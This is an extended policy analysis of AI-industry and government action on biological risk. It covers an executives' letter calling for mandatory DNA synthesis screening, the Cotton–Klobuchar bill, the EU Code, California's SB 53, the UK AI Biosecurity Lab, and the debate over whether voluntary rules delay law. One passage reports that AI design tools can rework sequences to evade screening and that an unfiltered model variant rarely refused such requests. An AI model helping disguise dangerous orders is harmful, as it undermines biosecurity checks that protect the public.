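On the day Meserole testified, two American policy organisations, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, published a letter calling for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA. The Forum did not organise it, and nobody signed on the Forum's behalf. The full text is in the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

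The signatories begin with the benefits of ordering DNA online, which has sped up vaccine development and given small teams abilities that only large institutions used to have. They then warn that an attacker could do great harm by ordering DNA, a risk people have recognised since scientists published methods for reconstructing viruses from strands of DNA more than two decades ago. In 2009 manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to develop voluntary safeguards.

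The signatories say the new factor is the pace of AI. They warn of a "real possibility" that lack of knowledge, which has kept attackers from obtaining biological weapons, will become much less of a barrier. But they add that support for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI, because scientists and governments had long recognised the case for it.

The signatories want legislators to require companies that sell synthetic DNA or RNA, and those that make the machines for producing it, to check requests for dangerous sequences and verify that customers are legitimate before shipping. Sellers would also have to keep records of orders and sequences, so that investigators could trace a threat that got past the sequence check. If someone bought four harmless-looking fragments from four suppliers and joined them together, no supplier would notice anything wrong, but investigators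 could later find all four orders. The signatories expect that knowing about the records would also deter some people from trying.

The letter ends by asking Congress to act "this session". The signatories also ask states to consider requirements based on existing federal and industry guidelines, so that the country has one consistent standard instead of conflicting laws. California was already considering its own bill, Assembly Bill 1864, according to *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an article in The Scientist by one of the signatories.

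### Who signed

The letter had 69 signatories when it came out, and dozens more people added their names later. Nine of the original signatories worked for Forum members:

- OpenAI: Sam Altman, its chief executive, with Jason Kwon and Boaz Barak
- Google: Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Pushmeet Kohli
- Microsoft: Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, and Eric Horvitz
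- Anthropic: Dario Amodei, its chief executive
- Meta: Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer

Two more signatories came from the OpenAI Foundation. Nobody from Amazon signed, so the letter is not a position of all six members. The most senior signatories from Google, Microsoft and Meta ran AI divisions, not the whole companies.

Eight signatories came from the DNA manufacturers Twist Bioscience, Ansa Biotechnologies and ATUM. One of them, James Diggans of Twist, also chairs the board of the manufacturers' consortium. These eight were asking for a law that would bind their own companies, which makes their signatures the most significant. Other signatories included Sayash Kapoor, a researcher known for his scepticism about claims for AI, and the leaders of Sentinel Bio, which paid for the wet-lab trial together with the Forum.

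### The evidence in the letter

The signatories' one factual claim about what AI can do in biology is that AI systems now outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about highly technical laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields. The text published by the Foundation for American Innovation gives no source. The wording closely matches SecureBio's result for the Virology Capabilities Test, which the AI Safety Fund funded, so the claim probably rests on that test. If so, the Forum's grant-making paid for the letter's main evidence, though the Forum had no visible part in the letter.

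The signatories call the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed". That is a fair description, since models beat virologists on one test, but a laboratory trial found no significant benefit for novices. The signatories base their argument on how quickly models are improving and on the low cost of screening.

Some press coverage was less careful. Mint reported that the executives had cited evidence that AI was eroding the barriers to biological weapons, but the letter describes this as a possibility. Semafor reported that they had called for laws to prevent people from using AI to create such weapons. That was the purpose of the laws, but a reader could easily think the executives had asked Congress to regulate their models, which they had not.

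The letter also omits much of what a law would need, such as who decides which sequences are dangerous, who checks that suppliers follow the rules, and what happens to suppliers that break them. The signatory writing in The Scientist goes further, arguing that a rule without audits or consequences is in effect voluntary.

### The bill in Congress

Congress already had a bill that covered most of these points. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* on 29 January 2026. The letter's signatories praised the legislative efforts under way but did not name a bill.

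The bill would require the Secretary of Commerce to regulate the sale of synthetic DNA and RNA. Congress Docket, a website that summarises legislation, reports that the Secretary would have a year after enactment to set the rules, working with NIST and other agencies. Suppliers would have to compare every order with a federal list of sequences of concern. The definition of a supplier covers those who synthesise and sell genetic material to people in the United States, so it appears to include foreign companies with American customers.

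PolicyRisk, another tracker, lists further duties in its summary, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Suppliers would verify their customers' identities, undergo audits, and help to detect orders split among several companies while protecting customers' privacy. These duties would go further than the letter's recordkeeping, which helps investigators only after the fact. Civil penalties could reach $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for a company. Regulators would also get a "sandbox" for testing rules and standards before applying them widely. Clearly non-hazardous materials would be exempt, according to Mint.

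The bill covers more than DNA orders. In *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) describe it as a first step towards fixing the wider lack of clear and accountable oversight of biological risks in the United States. The bill would also give the White House a task to complete within 90 days.

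Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026) lists endorsements of the bill from DNA manufacturers but none from an AI developer. The executives' letter came four months later, which suggests that they lent support to a campaign others had started.

The bill does not appear to have become law by December 2026. It went to the Senate committee on commerce, science and transportation, and the official U.S. Congress record shows only the version introduced in January. If it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026), a policy paper from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, names gridlock in Congress as an obstacle even though screening has support from both parties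 and industry.

### What the White House did meanwhile

The government can also act without Congress by attaching conditions to its funding. In May 2025 Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace the 2024 screening framework within 90 days. On 24 June 2026, more than 400 days later, Senator Jon Ossoff wrote to OSTP to ask whether it had done so (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). He quoted the executives' warning about biological weapons and went further than they had, asking whether the government should regulate the use of AI in biology and whether the country needs a new agency with authority over AI.

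According to Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, the federal standard for DNA screening was due to change on 13 October. Suppliers would then have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if those sequences do not resemble anything on a government list. As of 2 October, the government had not issued the guidance it had promised for this change.

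The administration has also adopted a new DNA screening policy for federally funded science. Under a policy of this kind, a university laboratory with a federal grant has to buy from a supplier that screens, but a start-up funded by investors does not. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) article *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls the system workable and argues that Congress can close this gap.

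### Who would have to change

The table sets out what each request would mean in law.

| Document | Addressed to | Main requests | Who would have a new legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum comment, September 2024 | NIST and the US AI Safety Institute | Marginal risk; laboratory experts; limits on publishing tests | Nobody, since the guidance is voluntary |
| Forum comment, December 2024 | The same | Research on AI and biological tools; reporting norms | Nobody |
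| Forum response, March 2025 | White House | Measurement science; standards; voluntary testing | Nobody |
| Forum testimony, June 2026 | House subcommittee | Use of existing channels; legal clarity on sharing | Nobody |
| Executives' open letter, June 2026 | Congress and state legislators | Mandatory screening and records | Makers of DNA and RNA, and of the machines that produce them |

The only request for a binding rule therefore applies to another industry. The AI companies have a reasonable argument for this. Screening can stop an attacker whichever model they used, including one without safeguards. It is also a familiar technique that suppliers already use, while nobody has an equally settled way to test a model for biological danger.

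The manufacturers also have commercial reasons to want a law. The Counterfactual's *AI Can Already Evade DNA Synthesis Screening* (2026) puts the price of synthetic DNA at 7 to 9 cents a base in some cases, so a 1,000-base order brings in $70 to $90. If an employee spends an hour checking an unfamiliar customer, the supplier could lose money on the sale, while a competitor that does not check keeps the profit. Screening software need not cost much. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), based partly on interviews with manufacturers, lists several free tools.

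A law that the largest suppliers want may also favour them. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to its own advantage, as a risk of screening policy, while AEI argues that uniform standards help prevent it. Uniform rules leave less room for special treatment, but a large supplier that already screens is likely to have more influence than a new one over the list of sequences to screen for and the conditions for passing an audit.

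Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), reporting on the letter in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, noted that the executives were asking for protection against a threat their own technology had helped create. The signatories point out that many of the largest and most responsible DNA suppliers already screen voluntarily, but they still want a law requiring it. The same argument applies to their own industry, where the Forum's members publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but the Forum has not asked for a law requiring every frontier developer to have one.

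Some of this contrast is justified, because a government can give a DNA supplier a list of sequences to check but cannot yet give an AI company an agreed test with a pass mark. Even without such a test, a law could require AI companies to keep records of serious misuse, which is close to what the signatories ask of DNA suppliers.

The Counterfactual makes a more technical objection, that AI can already help people evade screening and the bill does not address this. An AI design tool can change a sequence so that it no longer looks like the original but may still work the same way, and a supplier that only checks for resemblance would miss it. On this view, the executives are asking other companies to carry out screening that AI is making less effective.

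The objection is strong against a fixed list of sequences, but it does not show that screening is useless. The Frontier Model Forum cites tests in which upgraded software caught some of the sequences that AI had reworked or split up. A standard based on what a sequence does, like the one due in October, would also partly answer the objection if suppliers can apply it. AI companies can help too, by having their models refuse to help disguise an order. SecureBio found that an early variant of an OpenAI model, with its biological filters off, rarely refused such requests, which is a reason not to assume that models will refuse. Neither the Forum, in its submissions, nor the executives, in their letter, asked for a rule on such refusals.

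The Forum itself has come closest to endorsing a screening law in its July 2026 brief on agents and biological tools, which calls DNA synthesis screening an important safeguard and cites the executives' letter in a footnote. The sentence that the footnote supports does not include the word "mandatory". Directly asking Congress for the law would conflict with the Forum's policy against lobbying, and it is unclear whether all six members would agree, because Amazon is absent from the letter.

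## Which of the Forum's ideas have public bodies taken up?

Laws and official guidance now contain several ideas that also appear in the Frontier Model Forum's briefs, such as safety frameworks and capability thresholds for biological weapons. In most cases a government, a research group or a single company published the idea before the Forum did. The EU's code of practice, the most detailed of the public documents, does not name the Forum in its commitments. The Forum's strongest link to public bodies is through its grants, because both organisations that received AI Safety Fund money for biological benchmarks are now helping the European Commission build its own tests.

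### Why a resemblance proves little

If a public document cites the Forum, its drafters evidently used the Forum's work. If it contains the same idea without a citation, the evidence that they did is much weaker, because they may have relied on earlier research or on the same specialists who advised the Forum. For example, *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that TC260, a Chinese standards committee, lists the loss of control over knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons among the risks of AI. The Forum has no Chinese members, and the committee did not need the Forum's briefs to reach this concern.

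Western governments had also identified the danger before the Forum published a brief on it. Peppin et al. (2025) note that Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, made biological threats a focus of AI testing. The order, which Trump later rescinded, also set a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It came nearly three years before the Forum's brief on biological AI tools. The EU AI Act and a NIST profile of generative AI risks both date from July 2024, according to a list of public documents by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The Forum's first biological brief came out that December.

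### The EU's code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has the most in common with the Forum's briefs. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission drafted its safety and security chapter over nine months, with comments from AI companies and civil society. The final version came out on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the Code is one way to meet binding duties under the AI Act. Five of the Forum's six members signed it, and Meta refused.

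The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the official text, does not mention the Forum in its ten commitments, glossary or list of risks.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists CBRN threats first among the four risks that signatories must always assess. The Code says a model could add to that risk by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or by significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. Lower barriers are close to the non-expert uplift threshold that the Forum's members share, but the drafters cite recital 110 of the AI Act, which already mentioned lower barriers to developing weapons in 2024. Greater impact resembles the "higher ceiling of harm" in the Forum's July 2026 brief, which came out a year after the Code. The Code also covers accidents, which the Forum's biological briefs largely omit.

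Like the Forum, the Code relies mainly on capabilities. For CBRN risks, each signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The Forum had argued for capability thresholds in February 2025, so the drafters could have read its case, and company staff who commented on the drafts could have repeated it. However, the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) already contained 16 commitments for the most advanced models in March 2025, two months before the Forum reported its members' consensus on biology. Anthropic had been using capability thresholds since 2023.

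The Code goes further than the Forum on how companies must respond to risk. A signatory must add a safety margin in case tests underestimate a model or safeguards fail. It may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable, and otherwise must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary. A company that follows the Forum's advice would assess a model further or add safeguards, but has not promised to withhold it. The Code still lets the company judge what risk is acceptable, and it gives no figure for "significantly" either.

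One exemption in the Code rests on marginal risk, the idea the Forum pressed on NIST in 2024. A signatory does not have to meet the Code's security requirements for a model if people can already download a more capable one. This is reasonable, since a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. But as downloadable models improve, the exemption would cover more of the signatories' models. The Code does not apply the same exemption to safeguards against misuse.

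### Full reports for officials, summaries for the public

The Code and the Forum's March 2025 brief on reporting divide information between audiences in a similar way. Under the Code, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office its full safety framework within five business days of approving it. It also sends a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market, although the Office can allow a short delay. The report must include all relevant test results, an account of how the company enhanced the model for testing, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The public gets only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

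The Forum also favoured keeping enhancement methods within trusted networks. A company following its advice chooses which agencies to trust with the details, but a signatory must include the AI Office.

The Forum recommends that companies test a model without its safeguards. The Code also requires signatories to let an adequate number of independent outside evaluators do so, free of charge. A company can skip this outside testing for a model that is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. It cannot normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

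Under the Code, a company has two days to make a first report if its model led to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. A fatal biological attack would therefore come under the ten-day limit, and a foiled plot might not require a report at all. In May 2026, after the Code was written, the Forum similarly advised governments to leave near misses to voluntary sharing. The Code gives near misses more weight than that. They can oblige a company to reassess its framework, and reports on serious incidents must include any connected pattern of near misses that the company has detected.

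### Biological tools in EU law

In its December 2024 submission to the US government, the Forum asked for research on how general-purpose models interact with specialised biological tools. The EU Code covers the general-purpose model's side of this by requiring signatories to consider the model's access to tools, including other AI models, as a possible source of risk.

Biological AI tools mostly fall outside these duties. The AI Act directs its scientific panel to consider models that work with biological sequences, but the technical definitions in the Commission's later guidelines leave many of them out, according to Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law for Now*. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) compared the abilities of one such model, trained on proteins, with the steps of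 a biological attack. They concluded that its provider should have the same duties as the makers of the most advanced general models, although the Act's wording is ambiguous.

This gap matters for the combinations that worry the Forum, such as a large company's agent operating a small company's protein-design tool. The agent's developer has to assess the two together, but the toolmaker may have no duty to assess anything.

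### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has a well-documented origin outside the Forum. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A law firm's note, Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), describes it as a milder successor to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, amended it in July 2025 to include the group's findings. The experts may have read the Forum's briefs, so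 the Forum could have influenced the law indirectly.

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) describes four main duties that the act places on developers. They must publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. According to BillTrack50, a legislative tracker, the heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and developers have 15 days to report an incident.

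California's SB 53 covers biological weapons in its definition of catastrophic risk. In the bill's wording, as given in an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), this is the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion of damage, while doing something on a short list. One item on the list is "providing expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists mass casualties and expert-level help with a weapon as if they were alternatives, but under the bill's wording such help counts only when it risks harm on that scale.

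California's test therefore depends on the quality of the help, while the Forum's depends on who receives it. A model that guided a beginner through undergraduate techniques could cross the non-expert uplift threshold without giving expert-level assistance. A model that gave a trained virologist excellent advice on a pathogen but was useless to beginners would fit California's definition better than the Forum's.

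The act also sets its own baseline by excluding risks from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained AI model. A company therefore cannot excuse its model by showing that a rival's chatbot gives similar information. This baseline is closer to the fixed ones that OpenAI and Anthropic were using in 2025 than to the moving ones of Amazon and Meta.

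New York's RAISE Act also applies to large developers of frontier models. The Future of Privacy Forum compared it with California's law while RAISE was still a bill. At that time, the New York bill required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, while California's law required a "foreseeable and material" risk. The difference could matter a great deal in biology, where an attack is foreseeable but improbable in any given year. Under the bill's wording, a developer could have argued that no biological attack was ever a probable consequence of releasing a model.

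The table compares the Forum's positions with the EU's and California's rules, and shows which came first.

| Subject | The Forum | EU Code | California's SB 53 | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threshold | Significant help for people with little training | Lower barriers or greater impact; each company sets measurable tiers | Expert-level help, in an incident with mass casualties or damage | The AI Act mentioned lower barriers in 2024, before the Forum's 2025 consensus |
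| Safety framework | Recommended; members must publish guidelines on managing risk | Full text to the AI Office; public summary where necessary | Large developers must publish it | METR proposed the idea in 2023 |
| Test results | Main findings public; details for trusted networks | Full report to the AI Office; public summary where necessary | Public report before release; summaries of risk assessments to the state | The Code's third draft and the Forum's brief both date from March 2025 |
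| Incidents | Formal reports for events that meet set criteria | First report within 2 to 15 days | Report within 15 days | Both sets of rules came before the Forum's May 2026 brief |
| Penalties | None | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | The Forum has no equivalent |

In the first four rows, a public body expresses the same idea as the Forum, or a similar one, without citing the Forum. The Forum is not clearly the earliest source of any of these ideas.

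### Room for industry consensus

The Forum may have more influence on how companies comply with these laws than it had on how legislators wrote them. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework, alongside national and international standards, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. The EU Code defines best practice as whatever providers of the most advanced models accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risks. The Forum records what six of those providers agree on, so it is an obvious place to look for such practices.

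A company could therefore cite the Forum's briefs as evidence that its biological tests follow accepted practice. This would be weak evidence if the briefs only described what the company and its competitors were already doing. The consensus on non-expert uplift, for example, came from comparing the members' own frameworks, so a regulator who accepted it as an outside standard would in effect be letting the companies set their own standard.

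The EU drafters partly guarded against this. In several places, including the rules on evaluating models, the Code asks for the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. A company whose virology tests matched its rivals' could still fall short if researchers had developed better ones. California's phrase, as it appears in the digest, has no such addition. Developers there must describe their approach, which gives them more freedom to rely on industry consensus.

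Public rules have also started to shape private frameworks. Under OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026, a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses counts as a severe harm. California's law uses the same figures. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model text for AI developers, draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on METR's own comparison of company policies.

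### American and British agencies

The Forum made its most direct request to NIST, asking the agency to include an explicit instruction to measure marginal risk in its guidance on misuse. NIST's draft already compared a model with an attacker's other resources, so the agency had the core of the idea before the Forum commented. A clearer passage in a later version would be weak evidence of the Forum's influence, particularly as NIST had invited comments from anyone.

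The voluntary government testing that the Forum requested in March 2025 was also an existing policy. The predecessor of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and the Center has signed agreements with three more developers since the Forum's request. The Forum supported the policy when a new administration might have dropped it. That support may have helped, but the companies' willingness to hand over their models probably mattered more.

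The UK's AI Security Institute was testing models for chemical and biological dangers before the Forum published its first taxonomy. The Institute's staff have since moved on to studying specialised biological models and whether results on a computer hold up in experiments. The Forum has asked for research on both, but so have many scientists who advise governments.

The influence of the grants is easier to trace. On 3 February 2026, SecureBio (2026) announced that the EU's AI Office had chosen it to develop evaluations of biological threats. SecureBio is part of a group, led by the research organisation FAR.AI, that will monitor how AI might widen access to CBRN weapons. The group also includes Nemesys Insights, which built the benchmark on bacterial threats with AI Safety Fund money. SecureBio had already won a contract from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation for similar work.

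Both of the fund's biological grantees are working on tests that will support a binding law. The grants presumably helped them build experience, and the Virology Capabilities Test made SecureBio known to AI companies. However, SecureBio did not say in its announcement that the Commission will use that test, and a specialist organisation like this might have won the contracts without the grants. The Commission also gains evaluators who know the companies well, which helps in designing tests but could be awkward if the results are unwelcome.

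### Evaluations that remain hard to compare

The EU regime has not yet produced the common practice the Forum set out to encourage. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published on 19 October 2026, attributes this to rules that leave companies considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risks and report them to the AI Office. Methods, baselines and reporting formats therefore differ between companies, which makes it hard for officials to compare their evaluations.

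Suppose one company reports that 15% of novices completed a laboratory task with its model and 6% without it. Another reports that a panel of biologists rated its model 2 out of 4. Both reports could satisfy the Code, but an official could not tell from them which model was more dangerous.

GovAI also says that companies have concentrated on ordinary public releases and paid less consistent attention to settings such as trusted-access programmes, where a model may behave differently. For example, OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6 answers biological questions that GPT-6 Astra, the same model with stricter refusals, turns down, so testing only the public product would understate what approved customers can obtain. GovAI adds that officials can see little of how companies monitor, escalate and respond to worrying biological findings before and after release.

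The Forum's first three biological briefs covered testing methods, reporting and thresholds, including the choice of baseline. GovAI found 17 to 22 months after their publication that companies still differed on all of these. In the Forum's defence, it never prescribed a single method, and the EU's rules also cover companies outside its membership. Its vocabulary may have made the differences easier to describe. But a regulator comparing two models needs the companies to use the same baseline. The Forum left that choice open in 2025 and had published nothing to settle it by the following September.

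GovAI makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five. Under those five, companies would report biological uplift in a standard format and link each capability threshold to a named response. They would also evaluate trusted-access programmes, report how well their safeguards withstand attempts at misuse, and set up procedures for monitoring and escalation after release. Linking thresholds to responses would be new, because the Forum's members had agreed on a threshold but not on the response. GovAI belongs to the group that is building the AI Office's CBRN evaluations, so it is not disinterested, but it has a close view of what officials need.

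Some of the recommendations depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. The experts who chaired the Code's drafting had asked for it to be reviewed regularly, such as every two years, and for the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. Standard reports would help only if enough officials had the expertise to read them.

*BioTIER* (2026), the paper on SecureBio's refusal benchmark, says that most leading companies run their own proprietary evaluations and that the AI Act's duties are increasingly pressing them to standardise. If so, the pressure for comparable tests now comes at least as much from European law as from the companies' joint work.

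### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab on 24 October 2026, as part of a package of more than £600 million for AI security. In *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, the Cabinet Office says the lab will first work on detecting new biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. Hindustan Times says the lab will also try to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. That fits the lab's broad mission, which includes preventing AI-enabled threats, but it is not among the first projects. Most testing of AI models will presumably stay with the AI Security Institute, which gets another £120 million from the same package.

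The lab takes up little from the Forum's briefs, whose list of outside defences is almost entirely about preventing an attack. It is closer to OpenAI's own proposals. The company's June 2026 action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, argues that societies have to build resilience faster than AI raises the risk. The government presents the lab as an extension of its own Biological Security Strategy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are taking part individually, and the announcement does not mention the Forum.

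The government is putting in £100 million, part of a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative. The other £65 million is for countermeasures against pathogens. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed support in kind worth up to £200 million, so the government is supplying all the money announced so far for salaries, equipment and buildings. It hopes philanthropists will add to this.

On paper, the lab will be an independent non-profit organisation, run by neither the companies nor ministers. It will have a scientific advisory committee drawn from universities, industry and charities, but the government had not named the members when it announced the lab. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, adds that there was also no director, site or start date, and no indication of how many years the £100 million has to last. That sum would pay for a substantial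 laboratory over two years, but would come to £10 million a year if spread over ten.

The lab could strengthen the state's own capacity. It will bring AI specialists and biologists together outside the companies, and work with the UK Health Security Agency, the animal health agency and the government's defence laboratory. The medicines regulator will use the collaboration to prepare rules for drugs designed by AI. Government scientists would also learn first-hand what the most capable models can do in biology, which officials now learn largely from the companies' reports.

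It could also make the state more dependent on the companies. A laboratory that studies dangerous pathogens needs answers that ordinary safety filters block, so its work will rely on special access granted by the companies. If the lab spent three years building an early-warning system around one company's model and its credits then ran out, it would have to pay whatever the company charged or rebuild the system around another model. Using several suppliers reduces this danger. Google DeepMind intends to offer access to its models, and Basecamp Research, a British company, will provide its own biological models.

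Anthropic also has a personal tie to the government through Matt Clifford, who leads its international affairs and used to be the prime minister's adviser on AI. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) quotes him praising the government's foresight. His move does not show that Anthropic shaped the project, but it is a reason to want the terms made public.

Earlier in October, the chipmaker Nvidia also pledged computing power, worth $250 million, to wider British research on AI safety. Such gifts let a government do research it could not otherwise afford, but make it rely on firms it may one day have to regulate. For the AI Biosecurity Lab, much will depend on whether its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic allow it to publish unfavourable findings about their models, and on who pays when the credits expire.

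## Has voluntary action delayed binding rules?

The AI companies' voluntary rules are probably not the main reason the United States has no federal law on frontier AI. Politicians who oppose regulation have pointed to the companies' promises, but they also had other reasons, some of which they gave before the companies made their latest promises. The EU, California and New York adopted binding rules anyway and borrowed from the voluntary ones. But the voluntary rules are weaker than the laws that members of Congress have proposed, and a company can rewrite its own rules at any time, so any delay they caused would matter.

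### The displacement argument

Displacement happens when private rules make binding public ones come later, weaker or not at all. The argument that this has happened with AI has four premises:

1. The companies' rules look adequate.
2. Legislators therefore wait.
3. The rules are weaker than a law would have been.
4. The companies can change them alone.

Even if all four are true, voluntary rules could do more good than harm, because they start earlier. Suppose AI adds one unit of biological risk a year, a law would cut that by 60%, and voluntary rules would cut it by 20%. With no voluntary rules and a law after three years, the total risk over six years is 4.2 units. If voluntary rules start at once and delay the law by one year, the total is 4.0. If they delay it by two years, the total is 4.4. If no law was ever coming, voluntary rules reduce the total from 6 to 4.8.

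The harm therefore depends on how soon a law would have come without the voluntary rules. Nobody can observe that, so both sides have to argue from what legislators did and the reasons they gave.

### Do the companies' rules look adequate?

Critics suspected the Forum's motives as soon as it launched in July 2023. According to AppleInsider's *Big Tech firms pledge to control AI*, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called it "an attempt to avoid regulation; to assert the ability to self-regulate". She wanted governments, as representatives of the people, to constrain the companies. Dupré, in *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*, mocked the Forum as an industry club and said sarcastically that self-regulation always goes well.

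Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, defended the Forum as a vital step in bringing the technology sector together, and said that companies creating AI had a responsibility to keep it safe and under human control. Confino wrote in Fortune that the founders aimed to help craft new regulations. He noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI, testifying to Congress two months earlier, had invited governments to intervene.

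Both sides were judging an announcement, and the Forum's later record partly supports each. The Forum has labelled most of its biological briefs preliminary, which is unlikely to persuade anyone that a law is unnecessary. But, as Bender might have predicted, none of its submissions on biology has asked for binding duties on its members. A body that simply avoids lobbying might not ask for them either.

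By 2026, several members of Congress from both parties considered voluntary rules inadequate. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, doubted that companies heading for the largest stock market listings in history would put safety ahead of shareholders' profits. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for mandatory testing of models before release. When reporters asked President Trump why they should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

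The companies' rules can therefore delay a law without convincing most legislators, as long as they satisfy the few people who can block it or give those people an excuse to do so.

### Did legislators wait because of them?

The events of 29 September 2026 look like a case of voluntary action displacing binding rules. At the White House, six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls. After the meeting, the House speaker, Mike Johnson, praised the industry's "statement of principles" and did not commit to any legislation. Trump said there had been widespread agreement on "self-regulation", according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*.

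On the same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board with power to set enforceable standards. A single objection blocks such a request, and Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the commerce committee, objected, so the Senate never voted on the bill.

However, Johnson held this position before the accord was signed. The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* reports that, in an interview the previous day, he said Congress should not "hyper-regulate" AI because the country would lose the race to China. The accord gave him something to cite in support of that view.

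Cruz also objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power. He wanted independent judges to have a role, and he wanted federal standards to deal with the growing number of state laws. He was working on his own bill on catastrophic AI risk with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that their talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the November elections. Cruz said this frustrated him.

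Two weeks earlier, the same procedure had defeated a bill by Republican Senator John Kennedy to require an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI models. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), fellow Republican Rand Paul objected that Congress should understand the technology better first. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the offer as another delay.

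Party politics also slowed binding rules. In June 2026, many Democrats preferred to wait until after the elections, when they might have more say over the result, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. Congress is also slow to regulate technology in general. Business Standard's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that a bipartisan bill on children's online safety has repeatedly stalled. In 2024, a Senate working group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI over three years, including on safeguards, but little came of it.

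The White House did replace a mandatory arrangement with a voluntary one. President Biden's 2023 executive order had required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office in January 2025. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes the order he signed on 2 June 2026 as closely resembling the old requirement, except that companies can choose whether to submit their models. They can do so up to 30 days before release. According to The Next Web, an earlier draft would have made testing mandatory and allowed 90 days for it, but the White House scrapped that version in May after weeks of internal conflict.

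Companies had already signed voluntary testing agreements with the government, so officials who wanted a lighter order could cite a working example, which may have helped them win the argument. But Trump had abolished a mandatory rule 17 months earlier without replacing it with a voluntary one, which suggests he would have resisted the stricter draft anyway.

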